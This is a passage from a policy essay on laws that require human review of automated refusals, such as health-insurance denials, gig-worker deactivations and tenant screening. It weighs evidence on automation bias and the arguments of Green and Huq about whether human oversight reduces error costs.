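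An insurer loses money when it wrongly approves a treatment, so it will look for those errors even if no law requires it to, but it saves money when it wrongly refuses one, unless the patient appeals. A rule that requires human review only of refusals therefore applies where the insurer has the least reason to add review itself. It is also easy to check whether the rule applies, since an insurer can hardly dispute that it refused. GDPR Article 22, by contrast, doesn't distinguish between granting a loan and refusing it.

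### Health insurance refusals

California's SB 1120 has applied to health insurers since January 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an insurer's software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do that. Ordinary staff may approve a request, and the ban does not stop software from approving one. An earlier version of the bill would have had a physician supervise software's approvals as well as its refusals, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

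The clinician has to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The clinician normally has five business days to decide, or 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat to her health. When the insurer tells the treating doctor about a refusal in writing, it must name the professional responsible and give a direct phone number. This gives the clinician some reason to read the file before refusing, because she may have to defend the decision on the phone.

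A legislative update from the AMA, the largest association of US doctors, compares similar laws that other states have passed with different wording. In Nebraska, an algorithm can't be the "sole basis" of a refusal. Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal personally and use independent judgement. Texas prohibits using an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". A doctor in Nebraska could therefore rely mostly on the software's recommendation, while one in Texas arguably couldn't rely on it at all.

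The federal government now uses the one-sided design in Medicare. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year trial in six states called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR). Technology companies check requests for treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as skin substitutes and spinal injections for pain. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* gives the aim as "auto-approvals" wherever possible, and requires a clinician to review every refusal. The critical newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered reported in *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* that Cohere Health, which handles Texas, claims its technology is "never used to deny care".

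However, WISeR gives the companies a much stronger reason to refuse than most decision-makers have. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company earns a share of the savings when it refuses a request. According to HFMA, a professional body for healthcare finance staff, the American Hospital Association put the share at 10% to 20% and called it a "perverse incentive". At 15%, a company would earn about $300 by refusing a $2,000 treatment. A clinician who corrects a wrongful refusal costs her employer that fee, much as correcting a fraud finding would have cost Michigan's unemployment agency money.

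CMS has tried to offset this. The company gets nothing for a refusal that someone later overturns, so a wrongful refusal earns it money mainly when the doctor gives up. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company must process it at its own expense. CMS also audits decisions and can expel a company from the trial. But according to EFF, a digital rights group that sued for records about the trial, a low quality score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%, or $15 to $30 of the $300.

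In Texas, the companies and officials estimated that 62% of requests succeeded at first. Healthcare Dive reported that EFF's lawsuit cited a figure of 84% after human review. If both figures are right, more than half of the requests that initially failed should have succeeded or needed only better paperwork. The figures are weak evidence because they come from a newspaper article cited in a lawsuit, but they suggest that reviewing refusals can reverse many of them.

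Requiring human review only for refusals does not help someone whose request is approved correctly but slowly. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old rancher in Oklahoma, drove two and a half hours for a spinal injection and learned on arrival that he now needed approval. He was never refused the injection, but he had to come back about a month later, and the two trips took 10 hours of driving, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026).

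Other patients may never have asked. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reported that in the trial's first six months, use of spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to other states, and use of the other targeted services fell by 19.5%. The researchers couldn't tell whether patients had needed the care they didn't get. The drop shows the effect of requiring approval, so it doesn't show whether requiring a human for refusals works.

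### Drivers' accounts, online posts, insurance claims and visas

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders and drivers. Under Article 10, a decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being". The rule also covers any other decision of "equivalent detriment", which should prevent software from cutting off a driver's jobs while leaving her account open. Software may still open accounts, assign work and pay people. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

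This rule goes further than the GDPR did for the Uber drivers in the Dutch case, because it has no exception for consent or contract. A human has to make the decision before the driver loses her income. The driver can also ask for a review afterwards, and the platform must answer within two weeks.

For online posts, the EU chose human review on request. The Digital Services Act lets a platform's software remove a post immediately, but if the user complains, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely on the basis of automated means". If a person had to approve each removal first, thousands of scams and threats would stay online while awaiting review. The rule is also less one-sided than the others, because someone who reported a post can complain if the platform leaves it up. If the post is an intimate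 picture of the person who reported it, wrongly leaving it up harms that person far more than wrongly removing it would harm the poster.

Under an exception in Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, an insurer may decide a claim entirely by software if it grants the claimant's request. Software could therefore pay a €3,000 claim in full without human review, but an offer of €2,500 would presumably need a person unless another exception applied. One such exception lets software pay less than a patient asked for when it applies a binding fee schedule for medical treatment, provided that the patient can then get a human to intervene. This seems sensible, since looking up a fixed fee leaves less room for error than judging whether someone needed an operation.

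Canada's immigration department built a similar arrangement into the software it has used since 2018 to sort some visitor visa applications. The software can find a routine applicant eligible, but an officer must still check whether she is admissible, for example whether she has a criminal record. According to the department, the software neither refuses applications nor recommends refusing them. It sends all non-routine applications to an officer, who assesses them from the start.

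### California's SB 947 on discipline and dismissal

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which will apply from 1 July 2027. He had vetoed a broader bill the year before. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. This law places no check on software that recommends raises and promotions or rejects job applicants.

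If an employer relies "primarily" on the software, a human reviewer has to corroborate its output. If the reviewer can't, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it against the worker. This is a good feature because the worker keeps her job in doubtful cases. In Michigan, by contrast, a software finding of fraud stood unless the accused person overturned it.

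But the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner, which was broken for two days, recorded 20% fewer parcels than her target. A reviewer who checks the scanner's records will confirm the shortfall. A conversation with the packer's supervisor might reveal the fault. The law lists witness interviews and personnel files among the evidence a reviewer can use, but doesn't require either.

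An article in National Law Review (2026) points out that the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so employers will probably argue that the software was only one factor among several. That argument is harder to make because, once someone shows that the employer used software to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. The employer must also tell the worker about the software and the human check when it informs her of the decision.

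The penalty is $500 per violation. A worker who earns $1,000 a week and takes 10 weeks to find another job loses $10,000. If the state catches one violation in 20, an employer that skips the check would pay $25 on average, less than the cost of an hour of a manager's time. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, so the average may be higher. The state's Labor Commissioner can also order temporary relief during an investigation, which could prevent some of the worker's interim loss. However, an article in National Law Review (2026) objects that workers can't sue for their lost wages under the law. They can sue on the state's behalf for civil penalties, but these don't compensate them for their losses.

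That article also notes that the law leaves out gig workers. The California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) analysed an earlier version in April, which covered "deactivation" decisions, in which an app cuts off a driver. The final ban covers only discipline and termination, although the word "deactivation" still appears in the clause on the burden of proof. So SB 947 does not give drivers in Los Angeles the right, which drivers in Paris should have, to have a person decide before they lose their accounts.

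### Colorado's "commercially reasonable" review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers more kinds of decision than SB 947 but requires less. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to housing, jobs, loans, education, insurance and several other areas. When software has materially influenced a decision, someone who suffers an "adverse outcome", which includes a refusal or a much worse price, can ask for inaccurate data to be corrected and for a human to reconsider the decision.

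The reviewer must have authority to override the decision. She must consider the available primary evidence, such as the court record behind an eviction entry, and must not "default to the system output". A Colorado landlord could no longer tell an applicant like Mary Louis that he accepts no appeals and can't override her score, at least where a review is reasonable.

The company only has to offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", which can be read in two ways. In the earlier example of review on request, 560 rejected applicants asked the landlord to look again. The reviews cost him $24,800 and saved him $4,800. If "commercially reasonable" means profitable, he can refuse every request. But the reviews also saved applicants $72,000, so if their losses count, he should do them. These two readings match the two earlier conditions for worthwhile review.

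Colorado's Department of Law seems to have chosen something close to the broader reading. The rules it adopted on 19 November 2026 list the potential harm to the consumer alongside the cost and technical feasibility of review and the availability of qualified staff, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A company that declines to review has to support its decision with specific evidence, so it must write down the costs and harms, though it has a reason to understate the harms.

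An August draft of the rules, summarised by the law firm Duane Morris (2026), was more detailed. Under the draft, the reviewer should if possible be independent of whoever made the first decision, and couldn't use automated decision-making software. The draft presumed review to be reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need. A company would have 45 days to finish the review and should suspend the decision in the meantime if possible. For an employee facing dismissal, suspension would prevent most of the interim loss. For a rental applicant, it would mean holding a flat empty for up to 45 days. That would cost $2,250 at $50 a day, so landlords would probably say that suspension wasn't possible. The department revised this draft in October before adopting the final rules.

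The Act doesn't cover technologies used to prevent fraud, and it exempts most healthcare organisations. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that, in the department's view, the Act doesn't apply to state or local government either. Software like Michigan's would therefore be excluded both because a state agency runs it and because it is used to find fraud, even though false accusations of fraud are among the worst errors in this area.

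Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and until 2030 he usually has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. For the first year the legislature gave his department $46,190, enough for 0.4 of an employee.

Colorado's attorney general can't enforce the state's AI law for now. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to stop the original law, and the federal government joined the case in April 2026. On 27 April the court approved an order that bars the attorney general from investigating or penalising violations of that law or its replacement until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) explains that the bar covers violations up to 14 days after that ruling, so he apparently can't punish them later. xAI had until 17 December, 28 days after the rules were adopted, to make its request, but Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update*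 (2026) warned that it might not file. The order leaves the replacement law in place, so companies will have a legal duty to offer reviews from 1 January, but an applicant whose request they ignore may have nobody to complain to.

### When a wrong approval hurts somebody else

Even in health insurance, a wrong approval can harm people other than the insurer, although the table for the health insurer lists it as the insurer's problem. A patient can suffer from an unnecessary operation, and everyone who pays premiums or taxes shares the cost of a bad claim. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years, according to the health department's inspector general, who had major concerns about fraud. In Germany, if software pays a false claim that a driver hit another car, the driver may lose her no-claims discount.

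The problem is more serious when an approval puts someone in danger. A ride-hailing platform that approves a driver with a forged licence exposes passengers and other road users to a risk they don't know about. The Platform Work Directive doesn't require a person to check the approval, though it requires one to remove the driver later. The platform has some reason to be careful, since a crash would bring bad publicity, but others would bear most of the harm. If the need for human review depends on who bears the cost of errors, a person should check both the approval and the removal.

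Waiting for a person can also be dangerous. Suppose 10% of reports that a driver was drunk are true. Wrongly suspending a driver for a day costs her $150, and leaving a drunk driver on the road for a day does $2,000 of harm on average. Suspending the driver at once then costs an average of $135 per report (90% of $150), while waiting a day for a human decision costs $200 (10% of $2,000). On these invented figures, software should suspend the driver immediately and a person should review the case as soon as possible. As worded, Article 10 of the directive doesn't allow even a one-day suspension without a human decision. A platform can still comply safely by paying someone to review reports at night.

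Scarce benefits are the hardest case for a one-sided rule, because giving one to the wrong person takes it away from somebody else. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) discusses a programme in Togo that used phone data to find the poorest 29% of households and give them cash. In the rural evaluation, the programme chose 47% of eligible households, and 47% of the households it chose were eligible. So for every 100 eligible households, it left out 53 and chose 53 ineligible ones instead.

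Nowak's own software ranks households for aid and leaves the decision to a person, under the rule that it "may not reject anyone on its own". But if there is money for 1,000 households, the family in place 1,001 gets nothing, even if nobody refuses it or opens its file. A better rule for scarce benefits would have a person compare the households just above the cut-off with those just below it, since a small ranking mistake there changes who gets help.

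### Approving to avoid the review

Requiring human review only for refusals makes them more expensive than approvals, which may change the decisions. If a doctor's review costs an insurer $50 and she upholds 80% of the refusals the software proposes, refusing saves the insurer money only when the treatment costs more than $62.50. Below that, it is cheaper to approve everything, including tests that do no good. Patients will mostly be happy with this, and the insurer might have been wasting money by checking such small requests anyway. But if laboratories notice, they have a reason to bill for more $60 tests, and premiums will rise.

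Requiring a human for every rejection can also leave outright acceptances unchanged. The landlord, for example, would accept the same applicants outright, because he already prefers reviewing those just below the cut-off for acceptance to rejecting them. The rule would affect only applicants with less than a 44% chance of being good tenants, whom he now rejects without review.

The shift is most worrying when a wrong approval harms outsiders. A platform that must pay a person to review each decision to remove a driver, but pays little when a driver hurts someone, may leave more dangerous drivers on its app.

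Decision-makers can also avoid issuing a formal refusal. An insurer could keep asking for one more document, and a lender could offer a loan at a rate nobody would accept. SB 1120 partly addresses this by covering delays and changes to treatment as well as refusals, and Colorado's law covers much worse prices.

### Signing the refusals

The cheapest way to comply is to have someone sign whatever the software proposes. Two of the WISeR companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the trial's first three months, according to EFF. Reviewing those refusals at 10 minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, or seven clinicians working full time for the three months. At 20 seconds each, it would take one clinician about three weeks. A rule that a clinician must review every refusal doesn't define which of these counts as a review. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public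 backlash* reported that critics of WISeR argue busy clinicians often defer to the software.

The one-sided design may make this worse. An officer who handles only the applications that software declined to approve knows that something about each one looked unusual, even if the software made no recommendation. Most refusals are also right. In the inspector general's sample of Medicare Advantage refusals, 13% should have been approvals, so a reviewer who upheld a similar batch without reading it would be right 87% of the time but would catch none of the wrong refusals.

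For the same reason, Colorado's ban on defaulting to the software's output is hard to enforce. If a reviewer upholds 95% of refusals, the software may be very good or she may not be reading the files. A decision-maker could find out by adding to her pile some files that clearly deserve approval and checking whether she refuses those too.

Texas's wording might prevent the problem more directly. If an automated system can't make a refusal even "partly", an insurer's safest way to comply is to hide the software's recommendation from the doctor. She would then have to form her own opinion, which takes longer, and the insurer would lose much of what it hoped to save on the refusals.

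## Whether human review reduces the errors that outsiders bear

If a landlord has staff check each of his 10,000 rejections, the benefits to everyone combined exceed the costs only if the reviewer catches more than about 43% of the wrong rejections. The earlier example used invented rates, with the reviewer catching 60% of the wrong rejections and wrongly reversing 1% of the correct ones. The table shows the net gain or loss per rejection, for everyone combined, at other rates.

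| Wrong rejections caught | 1% of correct rejections reversed | 5% reversed | 10% reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | −$29.20 | −$48.40 | −$72.40 |
| 45% | $2.80 | −$16.40 | −$40.40 |
| 60% | $22.00 | $2.80 | −$21.20 |
| 80% | $47.60 | $28.40 | $4.40 |

A reviewer who catches 80% of wrongful rejections is worth paying even if she also lets in a tenth of the applicants the landlord was right to refuse, but one who catches only 20% isn't, even if she never reverses a correct rejection.

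### Radiologists who saw wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In 12 of the 40 cases, the suggestion was deliberately wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

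If the landlord's reviewers caught errors at these rates and reversed only 1% of correct rejections, the inexperienced ones would lose about $29 per file and the very experienced ones would gain about $3. The landlord's reviewers might catch more errors than the radiologists did, because a court record is easier to read than a mammogram and they can phone someone to check. But only 4% of the landlord's rejections were wrong, compared with nearly a third of the suggestions the radiologists received, and people who rarely meet an error probably look less hard for one.

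Some of the radiologists might have misread those mammograms even without advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes a stricter measure of automation bias from an earlier review, counting only cases where someone switched from a right answer to the computer's wrong one.

The problem may not be specific to machines. Gaube and colleagues gave people advice that humans had written, but labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice made their decisions worse whether or not it was labelled as AI. A supervisor who reads a clerk's reasons before checking the refusal could therefore make the same mistakes as one who checks a refusal by software.

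Other studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine that found automation bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine used paid online participants, who earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks they knew nothing about, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker in studies that gave experts a task from their own jobs, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so expertise doesn't always prevent automation bias.

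*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. Both kinds of study may be poor guides to an ordinary office, so a landlord who wants to know what share of errors his own reviewers catch will have to measure it.

### Fewer errors overall, or fewer against applicants

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI alone did better than people alone, adding a person tended to make the results worse.

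The argument for mandatory review compares software that decides alone with software that has a human reviewer. Showing that people decide better with a computer's help doesn't address that comparison. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that participants in an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately when they saw an algorithm's risk score, but did significantly worse than the algorithm. This result supports giving judges the score, but also raises doubt about whether they improve on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same experiment as showing no gain in accuracy from the score, but Green's later summary of the research says that algorithmic advice can improve people's predictions.

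However, review can reduce the total cost of errors even when it reduces accuracy, because accuracy gives every error the same weight regardless of its cost. Suppose the landlord's reviewer catches 60% of the wrong rejections and wrongly reverses 5% of the correct ones. She corrects 240 errors and makes 480 new ones, so two-thirds of her reversals are mistakes and the total number of errors rises from 400 to 640. Judged by accuracy, as in most of these experiments, she has made the system worse. But each error she corrects saves $3,200, mostly for the applicant, and each one she makes costs the landlord $500. After paying for her time and the delay, everyone together is still $28,000 better off.

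Evidence that reviewers lower accuracy doesn't settle whether they reduce the harm to outsiders. It would if the two kinds of error did similar harm, or if the reviewers' own errors also harmed outsiders.

Green and Chen looked at errors in each direction and found that the score reduced false positives (defendants wrongly predicted to be a risk) for both black and white defendants, although its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. This shows that a score can protect people from wrongful adverse decisions by humans. It doesn't show whether humans can protect people from wrongful decisions by software, but courts provide some evidence on that.

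### Judges who override risk scores

American judges often see a computer's estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. They are free to ignore it and frequently do. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports that judges in several places often overrode recommendations to release people, which raised the number of people in jail. Judges also often made harsher decisions about black defendants than about white defendants with the same score.

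Here human review increased adverse decisions. A likely reason is that a judge may face public anger if someone she releases commits a serious crime, while hardly anyone will find out if she jails someone who would have behaved well. The landlord's reviewer is in a similar position. Her manager will notice if she lets in a tenant who stops paying, but not if she upholds the rejection of a good one. A reviewer who works for the decision-maker may also adopt its view of which errors matter.

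Some of these overrides may not be errors. *Man and machine* cites Stevenson and Doleac (2024), who found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice on sentencing. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence because he is immature may be pursuing a legitimate aim that a prediction of reoffending leaves out. Longer sentences for black defendants are much harder to defend this way.

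Some judges make better decisions than the algorithm recommends. *Man and machine* reports that when researchers gave a model additional information, it got better at predicting those judges' decisions but worse at predicting the decisions of less successful judges. This suggests that the good judges were using relevant facts the algorithm didn't have, and that the others were overriding it for reasons that had less to do with those facts. If so, it would make sense to let only some judges override the algorithm, but a law that gives every defendant a human decision can't ensure that a good judge makes it.

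### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias leads people to miss problems that a computer didn't flag and to follow its advice when it is wrong. People who review rejections mostly risk following wrong advice, which means upholding wrong rejections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people may overlook signs of an error or believe that the system's judgement is better than their own. It also says that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface, and whether people are held accountable for the result.

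Reviewers often have good reason to believe that the software is usually right. Organisations tend to automate a decision because software does it better than staff in some respect, and then they ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green thinks finding those mistakes can be harder than making the decision from scratch. If the landlord's software is right in 96% of its rejections and the reviewer, deciding alone, would have been right in 85% of those cases, she has good reason to doubt herself when she disagrees with it.

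A human reviewer can do better than the software only if she has information it lacked, such as Mary Louis's reference, and the authority to act on it. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it usually can't do better.

Explanations from the software are a common remedy, but they have a mixed record. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which tests whether language models rely too much on other software, cites research on people showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A reviewer can check "Rejected because of eviction case 4471" by looking up the case and seeing that it ended in a dismissal, but "Rejected because of a payment risk of 0.71" gives her nothing to look up.

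Software that writes fluent reasons could make this worse. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research in which fluent help from a language model made people feel they understood a subject well, although they had learned the least. A reviewer may likewise find a well-written refusal convincing without noticing that nobody has checked its facts.

*Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias as ambiguous. But a reviewer with 20 seconds can't open a court record, regardless of how much she trusts the software. Quotas can also prevent effective review. Suppose a reviewer has to finish 80 files in an eight-hour day, which is six minutes each, and every override needs a written justification that takes half an hour. Each override uses up the time for five other files, so she may well let a doubtful decision stand.

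Reviewers may also fail most often in the cases where they could do the most good. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. If this pattern is common, reviewers catch a smaller share of the worst errors than their average catch rate suggests.

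Finally, some errors never reach a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs a system sends for review, though it tested only the routing, not the reviewers. In the earlier example, checking the 2,000 most doubtful rejections was worth $506,000. If the software's confidence scores were useless, it would in effect pick 2,000 files at random, and the same reviewer's work would be worth only $44,000.

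### Conditions under which review works better

*Trusting the Tool* reports that having people reach their own decision before they see the computer's answer reduces over-reliance, and Green considers this approach promising. The reviewer then has her own answer to compare with the software's, but the review costs more because she does the whole job. If this raised the cost of the landlord's staff time from $40 to $60 per file, the reviewer would have to catch 58% of the errors, instead of 43%, for the review to be worthwhile.

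*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists other conditions. Reviewers should know that they may override the system, and their training should include cases where it is known to be wrong. They should see how confident the system is and what drove its answer, and overriding it shouldn't hurt their careers when managers count how many cases they finish. These design principles are sensible, but the experiments above don't show how much each would raise the catch rate. Green also reports that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

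One of the better examples of human review in practice comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff see a risk score for each report of neglect and decide which reports to investigate. Green cites an evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), which found that staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors. These staff are professionals with full discretion to depart from the score. So human review can work, at least when the reviewers have experience and real authority, but a rule that merely requires a human reviewer doesn't guarantee either of these.

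### What regulators count as meaningful review

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of them defines "meaningful" precisely, but together the seven suggest that the reviewer must be competent, understand how the system works, be allowed to disagree with it, and consider all the relevant information without depending on it.

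In guidance on the GDPR, Europe's data protection authorities say that oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the UK regulator says that a rubber stamp doesn't count. Both also warn that a decision may count as fully automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. This test is awkward because a perfect reviewer would reverse only 400 of the landlord's 10,000 rejections and agree with the other 96%. If a regulator expected her to disagree 10% of the time, she would also have to reverse 600 correct rejections, at a cost of $300,000.

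In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may never change a sentence.

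Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the EU's AI Act mentions. The Act requires the system's provider to help overseers stay aware of it. But the causes of the bias also include people's motivation and how their workplace is organised, which the company using the system controls. A bank that sets its reviewers an impossible quota could therefore make the provider's on-screen warnings ineffective.

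Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer relied too heavily on the software requires knowing what she should have decided. That is easy to establish when an eviction record is false, but may be impossible when a lender refuses a loan based on a prediction.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

Adding a human reviewer can change who is held responsible for an error without preventing it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the organisations behind it.

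In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner used "quasi-automation" for systems that are automatic in practice but include a person who approves the output. He suggested judging whether that person has real control by factors such as her time, her qualifications, the information she can see, and her authority to change the decision.

The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit fits this pattern. According to Green, representatives of all three companies that produced the facial recognition system blamed its users. The police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a horrible investigation. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The investigation was poor, but the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Department leaders chose to use it anyway, and the detective had to work with it.

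Blaming the reviewer doesn't help Williams, and it weakens the department's reason to find a better system. It can also harm the reviewer, who took the job but probably didn't agree to be held responsible for errors she had no realistic way to catch. If she loses her job over one, the law has added to the people harmed by the decision-maker's mistakes.

Organisations can also use the reviewer to defend the system in advance. According to Green, Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When people criticised the algorithm, the service called it only a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

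Human review was supposed to make up for the fact that the decision-maker doesn't bear the harm of its errors. If having a reviewer also helps the decision-maker avoid lawsuits, bad publicity or a ban, it bears even less of that harm, which is a serious problem for the argument from error costs. A law could prevent some of this by stating that human review is no defence when the system itself was faulty.

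### Green's case for testing the reviewer too

Green concludes that governments should stop treating human oversight as a safeguard unless they have evidence that it works. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for important decisions would have to justify in writing both the algorithm and the form of oversight. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

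Some uses of software would be ruled out no matter how accurate it was. For other uses, the software's role depends on how reliable the algorithm is and how much individual judgement the decision needs. Software can decide mostly alone if the algorithm is reliable and the decision needs little judgement. People should decide without software if the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of judgement. In cases between these two, people decide by default, and software may help only if tests show that it improves their decisions.

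To run those tests, the agency would first watch ordinary people use the algorithm in an experiment, then watch the staff who would use it in practice, and keep monitoring the staff afterwards. Experiments with ordinary people are quick and cheap, but they tend to produce the most automation bias. The later tests with staff matter more, because an agency that stopped after the first experiments might wrongly reject a form of review that would work well with experts.

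This proposal fits the argument from error costs better than a simple duty to review does, because the decision-maker could no longer decide alone how many errors outsiders must accept. But the approval would come from voters or their representatives, most of whom will never be subject to the decisions, so it would protect outsiders only if those approving the system care about them. A legislature might have approved Michigan's fraud software, for example, since it brought in money and mostly harmed people who had lost their jobs.

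Green also argues that good review can make a bad system harder to oppose. If reviewers corrected every false match, critics of police facial recognition would find it harder to argue for a ban, even though many of them object to the surveillance and not just the mistakes. The argument from error costs doesn't address that objection, because it gives no reason to oppose a system whose errors someone reliably catches.

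### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor, goes further in *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) and argues that people shouldn't have that right at all. He begins with Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, who seems to need it. She was denied federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check, and no one discovered that the result was wrong until one conscientious person looked into it.

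Huq doesn't deny that she suffered, but he thinks the case is misleading because a system should be judged by the mix of all the errors it makes. Software often makes fewer errors than people do, and reviewers add new ones. For instance, predictions became less accurate when probation officers overrode a risk assessment tool. Huq also treats the federal sentencing guidelines as a very simple algorithm. After the US Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found wider racial gaps.

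He extends this objection to laws that offer review only to people the automated decision went against. For every Catherine Taylor who appeals, there may be several "Elizabeth Taylors", his name for people whose claims the software was right to refuse. Reviewers can't easily tell who is being honest. When an Elizabeth wins a welfare appeal, she takes money that could have gone to someone in need.

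How much this matters depends on how much harm a wrong reversal does. In the earlier example of provisional rejections, 240 wrongly rejected applicants objected, and so did 960 whom the landlord was right to reject. If a bad tenant costs $500 and the reviewer still catches 60% of the real errors, she could also reverse almost two-thirds of the 960 correct rejections before the procedure did more harm than good. If a bad tenant costs $5,000, that threshold falls to 6.5%. Most refusals of flats seem closer to the $500 case, but Huq's own example of bail is more like the $5,000 case, because a wrong reversal may lead to a violent crime.

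Huq also argues that review is often pointless when the law lists exactly which facts count, because new reasons can't change the answer. A driver accused of doing 60 in a 50 zone gains nothing by explaining that the road was empty, but it would help her to show that the car in the photograph wasn't hers. Even under a strict rule, the facts on file can be wrong, and people in Catherine Taylor's position mostly dispute the facts.

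Huq's alternative is a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning roughly a decision by software that doesn't rely on flawed data and meets common standards of performance. He says more work is needed to define how this right would satisfy due process, privacy and equality. It would rely largely on regular audits, and fixing the faults they found would help everybody. Reviewing one file at a time spends money that could have paid for audits and repairs, and it may let an agency put off fixing the system. This argument is persuasive for a shared error like the misread dismissals, but audits would do little for Catherine Taylor if her file was a one-off mix-up. Huq's answer to her is that a mistake doesn't by itself show that anybody wronged her. Based on the earlier moral arguments, she could reply that she bore a risk she never accepted and that a phone call might have removed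 it.

Cary Coglianese, another law professor, supports Huq in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* and adds that many people like dealing with machines. eBay uses software to settle some disputes between buyers and sellers, and customers who use that tool are more inclined to return than those who never have a dispute. This may partly be because frequent customers have more disputes. Buyers and sellers chose eBay, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how people feel when they are judged by a system they didn't choose.

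### Review as a brake

Huq also considers whether the wider social effects of automation could justify the right. He concludes that they can't, because more direct remedies exist, such as audits for automation bias and breaking up concentrations of power. But he concedes that automation makes each further use of power easier, and that requiring a person makes it harder again. For example, if keeping a human involved in the use of armed drones led a military to use lethal force less often, without seriously harming the war effort, there might be an obligation to keep one.

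Human review may protect people even when reviewers catch no errors, because the time it takes limits how many accusations an agency can make. By mid-2015 Michigan's software had flagged more than 53,000 cases of suspected fraud. Spending half an hour on each would have taken nearly 27,000 hours, or about 13 employees working for a year. Even if those employees had caught nothing, the agency might have lacked the staff to review every case and so accused fewer people.

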